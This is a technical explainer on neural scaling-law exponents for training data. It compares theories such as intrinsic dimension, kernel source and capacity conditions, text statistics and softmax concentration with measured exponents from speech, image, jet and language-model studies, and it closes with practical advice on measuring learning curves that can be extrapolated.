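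An exponent of 4/d is also best read as a lower estimate, because a problem may be easier than its dimension suggests. Suppose an input has two unrelated parts, with 5 and 10 dimensions, and the total loss is the sum of the losses for each part. Sharma and Kaplan point out that a network can learn the parts separately, so the harder, 10-dimensional part sets the exponent for model size at about 4/10 instead of 4/15.

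The intrinsic dimension d of a dataset can be estimated by comparing each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to its nearest. The ratio of the first distance to the second exceeds μ for a share μ^(−d) of the points. For example, it exceeds 2 for 25% of points in two dimensions but for only 0.1% in ten.

Sharma and Kaplan apply this method to the activations in a network's last hidden layer rather than the raw inputs, because a classifier can ignore details that do not affect the class. Their d therefore depends on the task as well as the data, and perhaps on the network. A forecaster has to train a network before measuring d, and the estimate can be too high if no single layer compresses the data fully. In experiments, 4/d matched the measured exponents closely on artificial data and less consistently on real data.

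### When the model is the bottleneck

The geometric argument assumes a model so large that only the data limit its performance. Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited case because more examples let the model resolve finer detail on the surface. They contrast it with a variance-limited case, in which a model of fixed size trains on many more examples than it has parameters.

In the variance-limited case, the exponent is 1. For any setting of the parameters, the average loss on n random examples differs from the true average by chance, with a variance proportional to 1/n. As n grows, the trained parameters approach the values they would have with unlimited data, and the excess loss is of order 1/n. This holds for any data set or architecture if the loss and the training procedure are smooth enough.

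The loss falls fast, but only to that model's floor, which may be high. Suppose a small model has a floor of 0.50, and ten times the data lowers its loss from 0.60 to 0.51. A developer might conclude that b = 1 and expect ten times the data to remove 90% of a much larger model's reducible loss. If the larger model is resolution-limited with b = 0.2, the same increase removes only 37%.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that these two regimes are not separate. In the linear models it studies, one resource is always the bottleneck. The exponent for that resource depends on the data, while the exponents for the others are 1. Forecasting the returns to more data therefore requires knowing whether data or model size is the bottleneck, both now and at the larger training set size. Hutter similarly notes that a model with a fixed number of parameters eventually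 improves as 1/n or 1/√n. He conjectures that any explanation of smaller exponents requires data of unlimited complexity.

### Kernel classifiers

The geometric account gives approximate exponents for the loss, but for kernel classifiers, theorists can calculate the exponent of the generalisation error itself. A kernel classifier uses a fixed function, the kernel, to measure the similarity between two inputs. It is equivalent to a linear classifier on a long, often infinite, list of features computed from each input. Theorists also use kernel classifiers as a stand-in for neural networks, because very wide networks behave like kernel methods under certain training conditions.

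*Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a data set by two numbers, both of which refer to the features in order from most to least variable.

The capacity exponent, written κ here, describes how fast variance falls across the features, with the k-th feature having variance k^(−κ) and κ above 1. A large κ means that the data vary mainly along a few directions.

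The source exponent, r, describes how much the labels depend on the leading features. Each label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features, and the k-th feature's contribution to the variance of that sum is proportional to k^(−(1+2κr)). A larger r therefore means a smoother target that is easier to learn.

Cui and colleagues calculate the error for two kinds of classifier. A max-margin classifier, or support vector machine, separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. A ridge classifier fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares, with a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation. Their exponents are

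b(max-margin) = κ·min(r, 1/2) / (1 + κ·min(r, 1/2))

b(ridge) = κ·min(r, 1) / (1 + 2κ·min(r, 1))

The max-margin exponent is always higher than the ridge exponent and can approach 1, while the ridge exponent never reaches 1/2. The ridge formula assumes that the penalty shrinks at the best rate as n grows. If the penalty shrinks faster than n^(−κ), the classifier overfits and its error stops falling.

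For κ = 2, the exponents compare with earlier results as follows:

| Source exponent r | Max-margin | Ridge classifier | Squared error of ridge regression on noisy data | Earlier bound for support vector machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 | does not directly apply |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The exponents for regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, are exactly twice those of the ridge classifier. This is because classification error is proportional to the angle between the learned boundary and the correct one when that angle is small, while squared error grows with the square of such a discrepancy. For r = 0.25, someone who applied the regression exponent to a classifier would expect to halve the error with four times the data, but it would take 16 times.

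The match with regression on noisy data is surprising because the labels here contain no noise. Cui and colleagues suggest that fitting a linear function to binary labels has much the same effect as noise.

The last column shows how far a valid upper bound can be from the actual curve. For r above 1/2, the earlier bound has an exponent of κ/(3 + κ), capped at 1/2, while the max-margin exponent simplifies to κ/(2 + κ). At κ = 6, the bound's exponent is 0.5 and the actual exponent is 0.75. *The Optimality of Kernel Classifiers in Sobolev Space* (2024) proves matching upper and lower bounds for a related class of problems, but these are also worst-case bounds.

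The calculation by Cui and colleagues is not a complete proof. They assume Gaussian features and use an error formula that they and other colleagues had proved only when the number of features grows in proportion to n. They conjecture that the formula also holds for infinitely many features, and their simulations agree closely. With noisy labels, the exponent changes from one value to another as n grows, so an early measurement could mislead a forecaster.

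They also tested the formulas on real images. For each task, they estimated κ and r from the data and used them to calculate the exponents. For max-margin classifiers, these were 0.39 for telling handwritten 8s from 1s, 0.28 for telling T-shirts from coats, and 0.07 or 0.10, depending on the kernel, for telling animals from means of transport. The measured curves agreed well with the calculated exponents. However, estimating r required fitting a classifier to the whole labelled data set, so this was a test of the formulas and not a forecast from a small sample.

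Kernels also connect the geometric account with one based on features. Bahri and colleagues show that if the variance of the kth feature falls as k^(−(1+q)) in a simple linear model with random targets, the squared loss falls as n^(−q). On a d-dimensional surface, the feature variances of a kernel with t continuous derivatives fall at least as fast as k^(−(1+t/d)). If they fall no faster than this, the loss exponent b equals t/d, which is again inversely proportional to the dimension.

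### Different causes, the same curve

An exponent of 1/3 could come from a memoriser with s = 0.5, a 12-dimensional surface with b = 4/d, or a max-margin classifier with κ = 2 and r = 0.25. It can also arise without a power law in the data. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 for training time from cross-entropy loss and the softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities.

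Dmitry Novikov concludes in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that a learning curve cannot reveal the internal structure of the system that produced it. He derives s/(1+s) from a general model of experience and notes that the formula also appears in work on debugging, assembly and repair. He then considers a quantity made up of many components, each of which shrinks exponentially at its own rate. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a common family of skewed distributions, the total after t steps is proportional to

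(1 + c·t)^(−g)

where c is a constant and g is the shape parameter of the distribution. For large t, this is a power law with exponent g. The components could be different learners or different parts of one network's error. Novikov argues that such curves are practically impossible to tell apart in real data.

This second derivation concerns training steps on a fixed data set, not training set size. The two are equivalent only if every step uses new examples. The gamma distribution also allows any value of g, so it can match a measured exponent but does not predict one. Still, a good fit to a power law is compatible with all of these causes, so a forecaster who has only the curve cannot identify the cause from it.

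Other evidence can help distinguish these models. Researchers can count item frequencies, measure the intrinsic dimension or estimate κ and r, and then check whether the resulting exponent matches the curve. They can also change the data. For example, making all items equally common should turn a memoriser's power law into an exponential.

What determines the exponent for language models is still an open question. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates it to two measurable properties of text, while *On the origin of neural scaling laws* raises doubts about how well models based on regression or discrete tasks represent language modelling. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) describes the origins of the power laws as still debated.

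The cause of a power law matters to a forecaster because curves that agree over the measured range can diverge beyond it. If the classifier is learning a finite list of items, the error will eventually fall faster than the power law. If the data lie on a slightly thick surface, like a pancake, the error could fall more slowly. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a large enough model might have to resolve the thin direction too, which would raise the dimension and lower the exponent.

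## How the predicted exponents compare with large-scale training

The best-known exponents in learning theory are 1 and 1/2, and the simple models of data allow almost any value below 1. Most measured learning curves have been shallower than the classical rates predict. Recent fits for large language models give an exponent b near 1/3, and theorists disagree about whether that value depends on the training text.

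### The first measurements across tasks

Hestness and colleagues at Baidu Research made the first broad set of measurements in 2017, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each task, they took a leading network design and a large training set, which they shuffled and cut into subsets. Each subset was about twice the size of the one before, and together they spanned two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset, they searched for the model size with the lowest error on a shared validation set, often retuning the learning rate and batch size as well. Each point on their curves is the best model they could find for that amount of data. They then fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes and took the exponent from its slope, which assumes an error floor of zero.

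| Task | Measure | Exponent b | Changes that left b about the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| German-to-English translation | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 | None compared |
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | Type and depth of recurrent network |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 to 0.095 | Training algorithm |
| Speech recognition | Share of wrong characters | 0.299 | Overall network design |
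| Image classification | Share of wrong answers | 0.309 | None compared |
| Image classification | Correct class not among the top five | 0.488 | None compared |
| Image classification | Loss | 0.35 | None compared |

The three image exponents come from the same networks and photographs. With ten times the data, the share of wrong answers would fall to 49% of its earlier value and the top-five error to 33%. A forecaster therefore needs an exponent for the measure that matters in the intended application.

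All but one of these exponents are well below 1/2. To check whether their method was responsible, Hestness and colleagues repeated the translation experiment under conditions closer to the theory. They trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, and fitted each curve with a floor. The exponents rose to 0.36 and 0.30, still below 1/2. They aren't directly comparable with the exponent of 0.128, which was fitted without a floor and allowed the network to grow with the data.

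Changing the network affected the coefficient a but barely changed the exponent b. Two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time, had the same exponent to within about 1%, as did two very different speech recognisers. In the character experiment, switching to a training algorithm called Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5%. At b = 0.094, training on about 1.7 times as much data would give the same improvement. Hestness and colleagues concluded that developers could compare designs on small training sets and expect the relative gains to carry over to large ones.

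With the largest subsets, however, the error tended to lie above the straight line. Hestness and colleagues put this down to larger networks being harder to train, and for language models retuning did close much of the gap. An error floor would bend the curve in the same direction. If R is the reducible error, the slope of the total error on logarithmic axes is

apparent exponent = b · R / (c + R)

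A straight-line fit gives an exponent equal to b multiplied by the share of the error that more data can remove. If b is 1/3 and more data can remove 30% of the error, the fitted exponent is 0.1. Many of the small exponents in the literature could be underestimates of larger ones, because the fits ignored the irreducible error.

A straight line on other axes can also mislead. In 2017, Sun and colleagues studied image classification with very large training sets and concluded that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, which Hestness and colleagues found curious. Over a modest range, a logarithmic formula is hard to tell apart from a power law. Suppose the error starts at 30% and falls as a power law with b = 0.1 over a 30-fold increase in data. Halfway along on a logarithmic axis, the power law gives 25.3%, and a logarithmic formula through the same endpoints gives 25.7%.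 But at about 130,000 times the original data, the logarithmic formula gives zero error, while the power law gives 9%.

### Six classifiers on one task

Batson and Kahn (2023), in *Scaling Laws in Jet Classification*, found a case where the ranking of classifiers on a small training set does not hold on a large one, which implies that architecture can change the exponent. Their classifiers pick out jets that began with a top quark. Jets are narrow sprays of particles produced in colliders. They trained six classifiers on up to 1.2 million simulated jets, though the slowest could handle only 35,000.

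The classifiers differed in both how they represented a jet and how they learned. One representation was a list of 313 numbers, called energy flow polynomials, that summarise how the energy is spread over different angles. Another was the energy mover's distance, which measures the work needed to rearrange one jet into another. The last was an approximation to a similar distance that takes less computation.

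| Representation | Learning method | Exponent b, no floor |
|---|---|---|
| Energy mover's distance | Nearest neighbours | 0.105 |
| Approximate distance | Neural network | 0.101 |
| Approximate distance | Nearest neighbours | 0.078 |
| Energy flow polynomials | Neural network | 0.064 |
| Energy flow polynomials | Logistic regression | 0.063 |
| Energy flow polynomials | Nearest neighbours | 0.037 |

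The classifiers' ranking by loss changed five times as the training set grew. With 1,000 jets, the nearest-neighbour classifier using the energy mover's distance ranked last. By 30,000 jets, it had overtaken two others.

This does not flatly contradict the Baidu result, because Hestness and colleagues compared neural networks with much the same inputs, while Batson and Kahn changed both the inputs and the learning method. On the polynomials, a neural network and a simple logistic regression had almost the same exponent, although the network's loss was much lower. Nearest neighbours, which cannot learn features, improved more slowly with more data on the same inputs.

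The exponents in the table come from fits without a floor, so some of their spread may come from differences in the floor. When Batson and Kahn refitted the two neural networks with a floor, both exponents rose sharply and their order reversed. The exponent for nearest neighbours on the approximate distance rose from 0.078 to 0.133. Adding a floor made the fit much worse for the remaining classifiers.

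A larger study supports that reading. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to sort simulated jets into ten classes. Fitting a formula with a floor gave b = 0.22, with a 68% interval from 0.21 to 0.23. They then varied the input, from three basic measurements per particle to 21, and from the 10 most energetic particles in a jet to 128. With the same network design, more detailed input considerably lowered the floor, which is the error that no amount of data can remove. It barely changed how fast more data helped, since the exponent stayed between 0.21 and 0.26.

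### Intrinsic dimension on real data

The geometric account predicts that b is about 4/d for data on a d-dimensional surface. Sharma and Kaplan had already found that this prediction matched artificial data better than real data. One reason, in the case of jets, is that there is no single d to put in the formula. Batson and Kahn measured the dimension by counting how many jets lie within a given distance of each other. Top-quark jets had a higher dimension than ordinary ones, and both dimensions rose at smaller distances, where more particles become distinguishable. Batson and Kahn suspect that the way the two classes wind around each other matters more for classification than the dimension of either.

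Their data also conflicted with linear models in which b is determined by how fast the variance falls from one feature to the next. In these models, a faster fall means a steeper learning curve, but the approximate distance had steeper learning curves even though its variance fell more slowly.

The account is hard to apply to text because, as Maissam Barkeshli, Alberto Alfarano and Andrey Gromov note in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious surface to lie on. Sharma and Kaplan's version partly avoids this by measuring dimension inside the network, where every token has become a list of continuous numbers, but the floor is still a problem. Researchers have reported exponents of both 0.066 and 1/3 for language models, which imply d = 61 and d = 12 respectively. An apparent match between 4/d and a measured exponent is therefore weak evidence until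 the fit includes a floor.

### Exponents for language models

Developers of language models often fit one formula to model size and data together:

loss = c + A·N^(−α) + a·n^(−b)

N is the number of parameters, and A·N^(−α) is the loss that a larger model would remove. Here b describes only the part of the loss due to limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues used this formula in their 2022 study of Chinchilla, a family of language models, and other researchers have since refitted their results. Earlier, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law with no floor.

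Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, refitted the Chinchilla results with separate terms for network width and depth. They also fitted two other families of language models, Farseer and Pythia. The Pythia exponents describe how the loss changes within each training run, with training time measured as the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla results separately for each model size and also trained small two-layer transformers on web text.

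| Fit | Exponent b | What it describes | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, recurrent networks | 0.066 | Loss against data, best model at each size | No |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | Loss against data | No |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 | Data term, fitted jointly with model size | Yes |
| Chinchilla, later refit | 0.37 | The same | Yes |
| Chinchilla, Liu and Gore | 0.34 | Data term, fitted jointly with width and depth | Yes |
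| Chinchilla, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.41 on average, mostly 0.3 to 0.6 | Loss against data at a fixed model size | Yes |
| Farseer, Liu and Gore | 0.35 | Data term, fitted jointly with model size | Yes |
| Pythia, Liu and Gore | 0.31 to 0.37 | Loss against training time within one run | Yes |
| Two-layer transformers, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.51 on average | Loss against data at a fixed model size | Yes |

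The fits without a floor all give exponents below 0.1, and the fits with one all give at least 0.28. Yizhou Liu and colleagues suggest in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that the missing floor may have made Kaplan's exponent inaccurate. Omitting the floor would produce a gap of about this size, since a curve with b = 1/3 looks like a straight line with an exponent of 0.095 on a log-log plot when 28% of its loss is reducible.

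The four Chinchilla exponents range from 0.28 to 0.41 even though they come from one set of training runs, so the choice of formula and fitting method alone can raise b by almost half. Barkeshli and colleagues found that fitting each model size separately reduced the squared error to about a sixth of the joint formula's. Separate fits should do better because they have many more free parameters, but the result also suggests that b varies with model size, which the joint formula does not allow.

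### Predicting the exponent from text statistics

In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Francesco Cagnetta, Allan Raventós and colleagues calculate b from two properties of a body of text. They start from the idea that a model with little data can use only the last few tokens to predict the next one. More data lets it use tokens further back.

One property is how much a longer context helps. Let H(m) be the entropy of the next token given the m tokens before it, which is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach with that context. They assume that it falls toward a limit as a power law:

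H(m) − H(∞) ∝ m^(−γ)

The other property is how fast the statistical correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. For each distance m, a matrix records how much more or less often each token in the vocabulary follows each other token at that distance than it would by chance. The correlation at that distance is the matrix's largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern. It also falls roughly as a power law, m^(−ρ).

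The exponent then follows in three steps.

1. Frequencies estimated from n tokens have a random error proportional to 1/√n. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this error, so the model can use tokens up to a distance m* at which (m*)^(−ρ) is about n^(−1/2).
2. Solving for the distance gives m* ∝ n^(1/(2ρ)).
3. If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss is H(m*) − H(∞). This is proportional to (m*)^(−γ), or n^(−γ/(2ρ)).

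Hence

b = γ / (2ρ)

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They counted token pairs to get ρ. To get γ, they trained a model on the largest available training set and recorded how its loss fell as they gave it more of the preceding text. They could not get γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Several network designs gave consistent values of γ.

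| Text | Entropy exponent γ | Correlation exponent ρ | Predicted b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data should extend the usable context 3.7 times and leave 65% of the reducible loss.

They then trained a new model from scratch at each training set size, making sure that neither model size nor computing power was the bottleneck. The measured learning curves agreed with the predictions. On WikiText, the 95% intervals for the measured exponent overlapped the predicted range no matter how many of the eight points were fitted. On TinyStories, the intervals overlapped the predicted range for fits to as many as ten of the first twelve points. This is a stronger test than an ordinary fit because no parameter in the predictions was adjusted to match the learning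 curves.

The theory also predicts that the amount of data a model needs to start using a token at distance m grows as m^(2ρ), so on TinyStories each doubling of the distance should take 3.4 times the data. The loss curves for different context lengths should then coincide when the axes are rescaled accordingly, and they largely did on both texts. For a LLaMA-style network on TinyStories, though, the match looked better with ρ between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

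Step 3 assumes that the model learns to use nearby tokens faster than it gains access to distant ones. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for contexts of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at each length fell faster than the predicted overall rate. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

There are good reasons not to apply these exponents to large language models. The largest training sets in the experiments let models use only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. On WikiText, the correlations fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so ρ could change at a larger scale. The evidence that b differs between texts is also weak, since the two predictions are only about 1.6 standard errors apart.

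In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Sara Kangaslahti and Jeff Gore also object that the data analysis leaves out the irreducible loss. The derivation includes a limit H(∞), but the rescaled plots set it to zero. Subtracting a positive limit would raise both γ and the measured exponent. The two might still agree, but b would no longer be 0.14 or 0.19.

### A fixed exponent from softmax

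Liu and colleagues propose a mechanism that gives b = 1/3 for almost any text. It depends on softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. To put nearly all the probability on one token, the network has to make that token's score much higher than the rest, and it learns more slowly as it approaches certainty.

Suppose the network has already learned which token should score highest in each context, and further training only multiplies all its scores by a growing factor λ. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest scores before this multiplication.

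1. The probability that the network still gives to the wrong token is about e^(−λΔ). This is tiny unless Δ is below about 1/λ.
2. Some contexts are nearly tied, with Δ close to zero. If such contexts keep turning up at a steady rate as Δ approaches zero, the share with a gap below 1/λ is proportional to 1/λ, and so is the reducible loss.
3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes λ in proportion to how fast the loss falls as λ grows. The slope of 1/λ is −1/λ², so λ grows at a rate proportional to 1/λ².
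4. It follows that λ³ grows in proportion to training time. λ is then proportional to the cube root of time, and the reducible loss to time^(−1/3).

If the model sees each token once, and the learning rate and batch size follow similar schedules in every run, training time is roughly proportional to n. The exponent for data is then also 1/3. The statistics of the text affect only the coefficient a.

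The result applies only while the network's probabilities are sharply peaked but still much less peaked than the correct ones. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to imitate a second network whose outputs they could make more or less peaked. The loss fell almost exponentially when the second network's outputs were flat, but settled into a power law with an exponent of about 1/3 when they were peaked. The same exponent appeared when they added layers, when they gave the data a power-law structure, and when they trained a small network on handwritten digits.

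Large language models fit the prediction well in some respects. Liu and Gore found exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, 0.34 ± 0.01 for Chinchilla, and 0.349 ± 0.009 for Farseer. Before fitting the Chinchilla and Farseer data, they removed the 10 of 245 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 of 404 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because they judged that these runs had not yet reached the power law. They chose the cutoffs that made the fitted parameters most certain. This is reasonable, but it favours points that lie on a clean curve.

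In Pythia, the output layer's scores grew at about the predicted rate at first, then stopped growing while the loss continued to fall, which did not fit the original account. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore now place the bottleneck in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier tokens to draw on. Attention also uses softmax and often has to concentrate on very few tokens. Late in training, the scores in some of Pythia's attention units were still growing with an exponent near 1/3.

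They tested this by training a 160-million-parameter model to copy the raw scores of an already trained one, which removes the output softmax from the loss. The output layer's scores levelled off, but some attention scores kept growing, and the last part of the loss curve still followed a power law with an exponent of about 1/3. This suggests that the output softmax is not the only cause. The proposed mechanism therefore passed a direct test, although it is now placed in a different part of the model than in the first version.

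Jet classification looks like a counterexample to the predicted exponent of 1/3. Vigl and colleagues trained transformers with softmax in a single pass over the data, using the same batch size and learning rate throughout, so training time was proportional to n. They still found b = 0.22, with a narrow interval. Their models may not have reached the regime where the theory applies. If they had, 1/3 may hold for language but not for softmax classifiers in general.

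### Power laws without power laws in the data

The memoriser, quanta and text-statistics theories all derive a power-law learning curve from a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the curve can arise without one. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from point to point at random. Every point has a similar number of links, so there is no long tail of rare items, and the correlation between steps fades exponentially. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next point.

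The loss still followed a power law, with a floor and an average data exponent of 0.75. The squared error of this fit was about 1/24 that of the best exponential fit. A program that counts which point follows which would have an exponent of 1 on this task. The transformer therefore learned more slowly than the data required, so its exponent must come at least partly from the network or its training.

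The experiment was repeated with sequences progressively more like language. Text in which each token depends only on the one before gave an average exponent for data of 0.55. Text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers gave 0.47 and 0.46, and real web text gave 0.51. The exponent for model size changed much more, falling from 0.98 for the simplest text to 0.50 for text from the two-layer transformer. If that pattern holds at larger scales, the complexity of a text affects the returns to a larger model more than the returns to more data.

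Neither theory of language easily explains these results. In text where each token depends only on the previous one, a longer context adds nothing, so Cagnetta and colleagues' mechanism cannot produce the power law. They could answer that an exponent of 0.55 reflects learning within the usable context, which they assume is fast. The exponents of 0.55 and 0.51 are also well above the 1/3 that Liu and colleagues predict. They could answer that the simplified text is too unpredictable to count as peaked, but that argument is weaker for real text. The networks were also small and fixed in size, which can steepen a learning curve.

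### What would separate the theories

Liu and Gore suggest that the two theories of language may each be right at a different stage of training. Early on, when a model's predictions are fairly flat, b would depend on the text and lie between 0.14 and 0.19. Later, as the predictions become peaked, b would rise to 1/3. A forecaster who measured only the early stage would underestimate the benefit of more data.

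Researchers could test this with artificial languages in which they can set γ and ρ separately. They would train the same transformer design on two languages with equally peaked next-token probabilities but clearly different values of γ/(2ρ), such as 0.15 and 0.45. Each run would make one pass over the data, with a model large enough that its size doesn't limit the loss. Because the languages are artificial, researchers could calculate their entropy and subtract it from the loss instead of fitting the floor. The two exponents should stay apart if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, whereas if Liu and colleagues are right, both should approach 1/3 and only the coefficients should differ. As a second check, researchers could make the next token less predictable while leaving γ and ρ unchanged. Only the softmax theory predicts that this would change the exponent.

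### A starting range for b

Until someone runs such an experiment, measured exponents are a better guide than any of the theories. For a large language model that sees each token once, 1/3 is a sensible starting value, and the different fits to Chinchilla range from 0.28 to 0.41. Across that range, ten times the data would leave 39% to 52% of the loss due to limited data, and a thousand times would leave 6% to 14%. The loss due to limited model size would not fall unless the model also grew.

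There is less evidence for other classifiers. The jet transformers had exponents of 0.21 to 0.26 with a floor, while the speech and image networks had error-rate exponents of about 0.3 without one. A starting range of 0.2 to 0.35 covers these cases, but a new task may fall outside it, as translation did with an exponent of 0.128.

Exponents below 0.1 should not go into the three-parameter formula if they come from fits without a floor. They describe how the total loss fell over the measured range, so combining them with a separately estimated floor would count the floor twice. A forecaster whose fit gives b = 0.05 should first check whether the fit left out a floor. If the fit gives b = 0.9, the forecaster should check whether the model was too small for the data.

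## Measuring a learning curve that can be extrapolated

Published exponents give only a starting range. A forecast for a particular classifier needs that classifier's own learning curve, and small faults in measuring the curve can change the forecast considerably. Suppose the true exponent b is 0.3 and a developer measures the curve from 1,000 to 64,000 examples. Careless tuning that raises the reducible error by 20% at every size increases the coefficient a but leaves b unchanged. If it instead raises the error by 20% at 1,000 examples and not at all at 64,000, a line through the two ends gives b = 0.34. The developer would then forecast that 9% of the reducible error will remain with a thousand times the data, when the correct figure is 13%. The most harmful faults are therefore those that affect small and large training sets differently.

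### The test set

The developer first sets aside a test set and uses it for every point on the curve. If a classifier's true error is e, the error measured on m test examples typically differs from it by about √(e(1 − e)/m). At an error of 5%, that is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 test examples and 0.2 points with 10,000. If doubling the training data lowers the error from 5% to 4.5%, sampling noise in the smaller test set may well hide the gain and make the right-hand end of the curve look flat or jagged.

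Viering and Loog suggest that when data are scarce, one can draw a training set of the desired size and test on the rest. This uses every example, but the test set shrinks as the training set grows, so the error estimates at the largest training sizes, which are closest to the sizes being forecast, can become the noisiest.

Test examples must not leak into the training data. A larger training set is more likely to contain a copy of any given test image, so leakage makes the curve too steep. To prevent this, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, searched for images from more than 90 common test tasks and removed their duplicates from the training data.

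Data preparation can cause the opposite fault. If a developer fills in missing values with averages from the whole data set, a classifier trained on 100 examples benefits from information those examples could not provide. Its error is then too low and the curve too flat. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) accept this shortcut for choosing between models when all the data are already available, but not for estimating how much data a task needs.

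### Sizes and repeated draws

Training set sizes should grow by a constant factor, such as doubling from 1,000 to 64,000. Those seven sizes add up to 127,000 examples, so one pass over all of them takes less than twice as much compute as one pass over the largest. With ten equally spaced sizes from 10,000 to 100,000, seven would lie between 40,000 and 100,000. Those seven crowd together at the right on logarithmic axes, and the slope depends heavily on the other three.

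Each subset should be a random sample of the data. If a developer adds emails in date order, a bend in the curve may come from a change in the kind of emails rather than their number. Keeping the share of each class the same in every subset reduces noise.

Drawing one training subset at each size is rarely enough, because that subset can be unusually good or bad. The curve's slope then jumps from one pair of points to the next. Yan and colleagues averaged over 25 random splits at each size. For neural networks, repeats should also vary the random seed that sets the initial weights. Averaging K independent repeats divides the noise from draws and seeds by √K. A bump in the curve was noise if it disappears or moves when the developer repeats the draws.

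Repeated draws become less informative as the subsets approach the size of the whole data set. Two random subsets that each hold 90% of the data share most of their examples, so their results differ less than results from two independent training sets.

### Tuning at every size

The best settings for a classifier depend on n, so Viering and Loog recommend tuning them separately for each training set. Settings chosen on the largest set raise the error on small sets, which makes the curve too steep. Settings chosen on the smallest set raise the error on large ones, so the curve flattens at the right. A developer might mistake this flattening for an error floor and stop collecting data. The tuning should use a separate validation set, because picking the best of many runs on the test set makes the reported error too low.

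Model size needs retuning because a network of fixed size eventually reaches its own error floor. Regularisation has to change with both model size and data. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, found that larger models trained on repeated data need much more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As they used more computation on a fixed data set, loss got worse with earlier recipes but kept falling when they rescaled the settings and combined several models.

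The training schedule also has to match the amount of data. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, usually rises during a short warm-up and then decays toward zero. A loss recorded partway through a single run on all the data is usually higher than the loss from a run planned to end at that point, because the learning rate is still high. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by lowering the learning rate before testing the model, which is called cooling down, at nine points between 3 billion and 100 billion examples.

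Because tuning large runs is expensive, developers often extrapolate the settings as well. For *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lingle trained 1,456 transformers to fit formulas for the best learning rate and batch size. When tested on a model with 4.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the predicted learning rate was wrong by a factor of about four. As a precaution, developers can try a few neighbouring values at the largest size, which takes less compute than a full search. If one of them clearly lowers the error, the last point on the curve was too high.

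### Leaving the guessing region

Points where the classifier is still close to guessing do not belong in the fit. When classes are equally common, guessing gives a loss equal to the logarithm of the number of classes. When they are not, the classifier should clearly beat one that always picks the most common class before its points are included.

Being better than guessing is not sufficient, because the curve may still be bending into its power-law region. The slope between neighbouring points helps to show this:

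local slope = log(error₁/error₂) / log(n₂/n₁)

Suppose the error falls from 90% to 88%, 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% as the training set doubles five times. The local slopes are 0.03, 0.14, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.31. The slope is nearly constant from the third size onward, where the error is 80%. A line from the first point to the last would give an exponent of 0.23 and make further data look less useful than they are.

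An error floor has the opposite effect, making the local slope shrink as n grows. If the slope is still increasing at the largest training size measured, the measurements have not yet reached the power-law region, and the developer needs larger training sets before making a forecast.

### Error rate or cross-entropy loss

Developers usually want to forecast the error rate, because users notice wrong answers. Cross-entropy loss is often easier to measure precisely, because it changes even when the answers do not. If a two-class model raises the probability of the correct class from 0.30 to 0.45, the loss on that example falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but the answer is still wrong. A further rise to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.20 but corrects the answer.

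Loss and error can also move in opposite directions. Suppose one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on 90% of examples and 0.4 on the rest. Its error is 10% and its loss is 0.55. A second model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on 95% of examples but only one in a million on the other 5%. Its error is lower, at 5%, but its loss is higher, at 0.70, because a few very confident mistakes dominate the average.

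Recording both the loss and the error rate at every training-set size is therefore best. The loss can show that learning continues when the error rate is too noisy to show it, but the loss exponent does not apply to the error rate, as with Hestness and colleagues' image classifiers.

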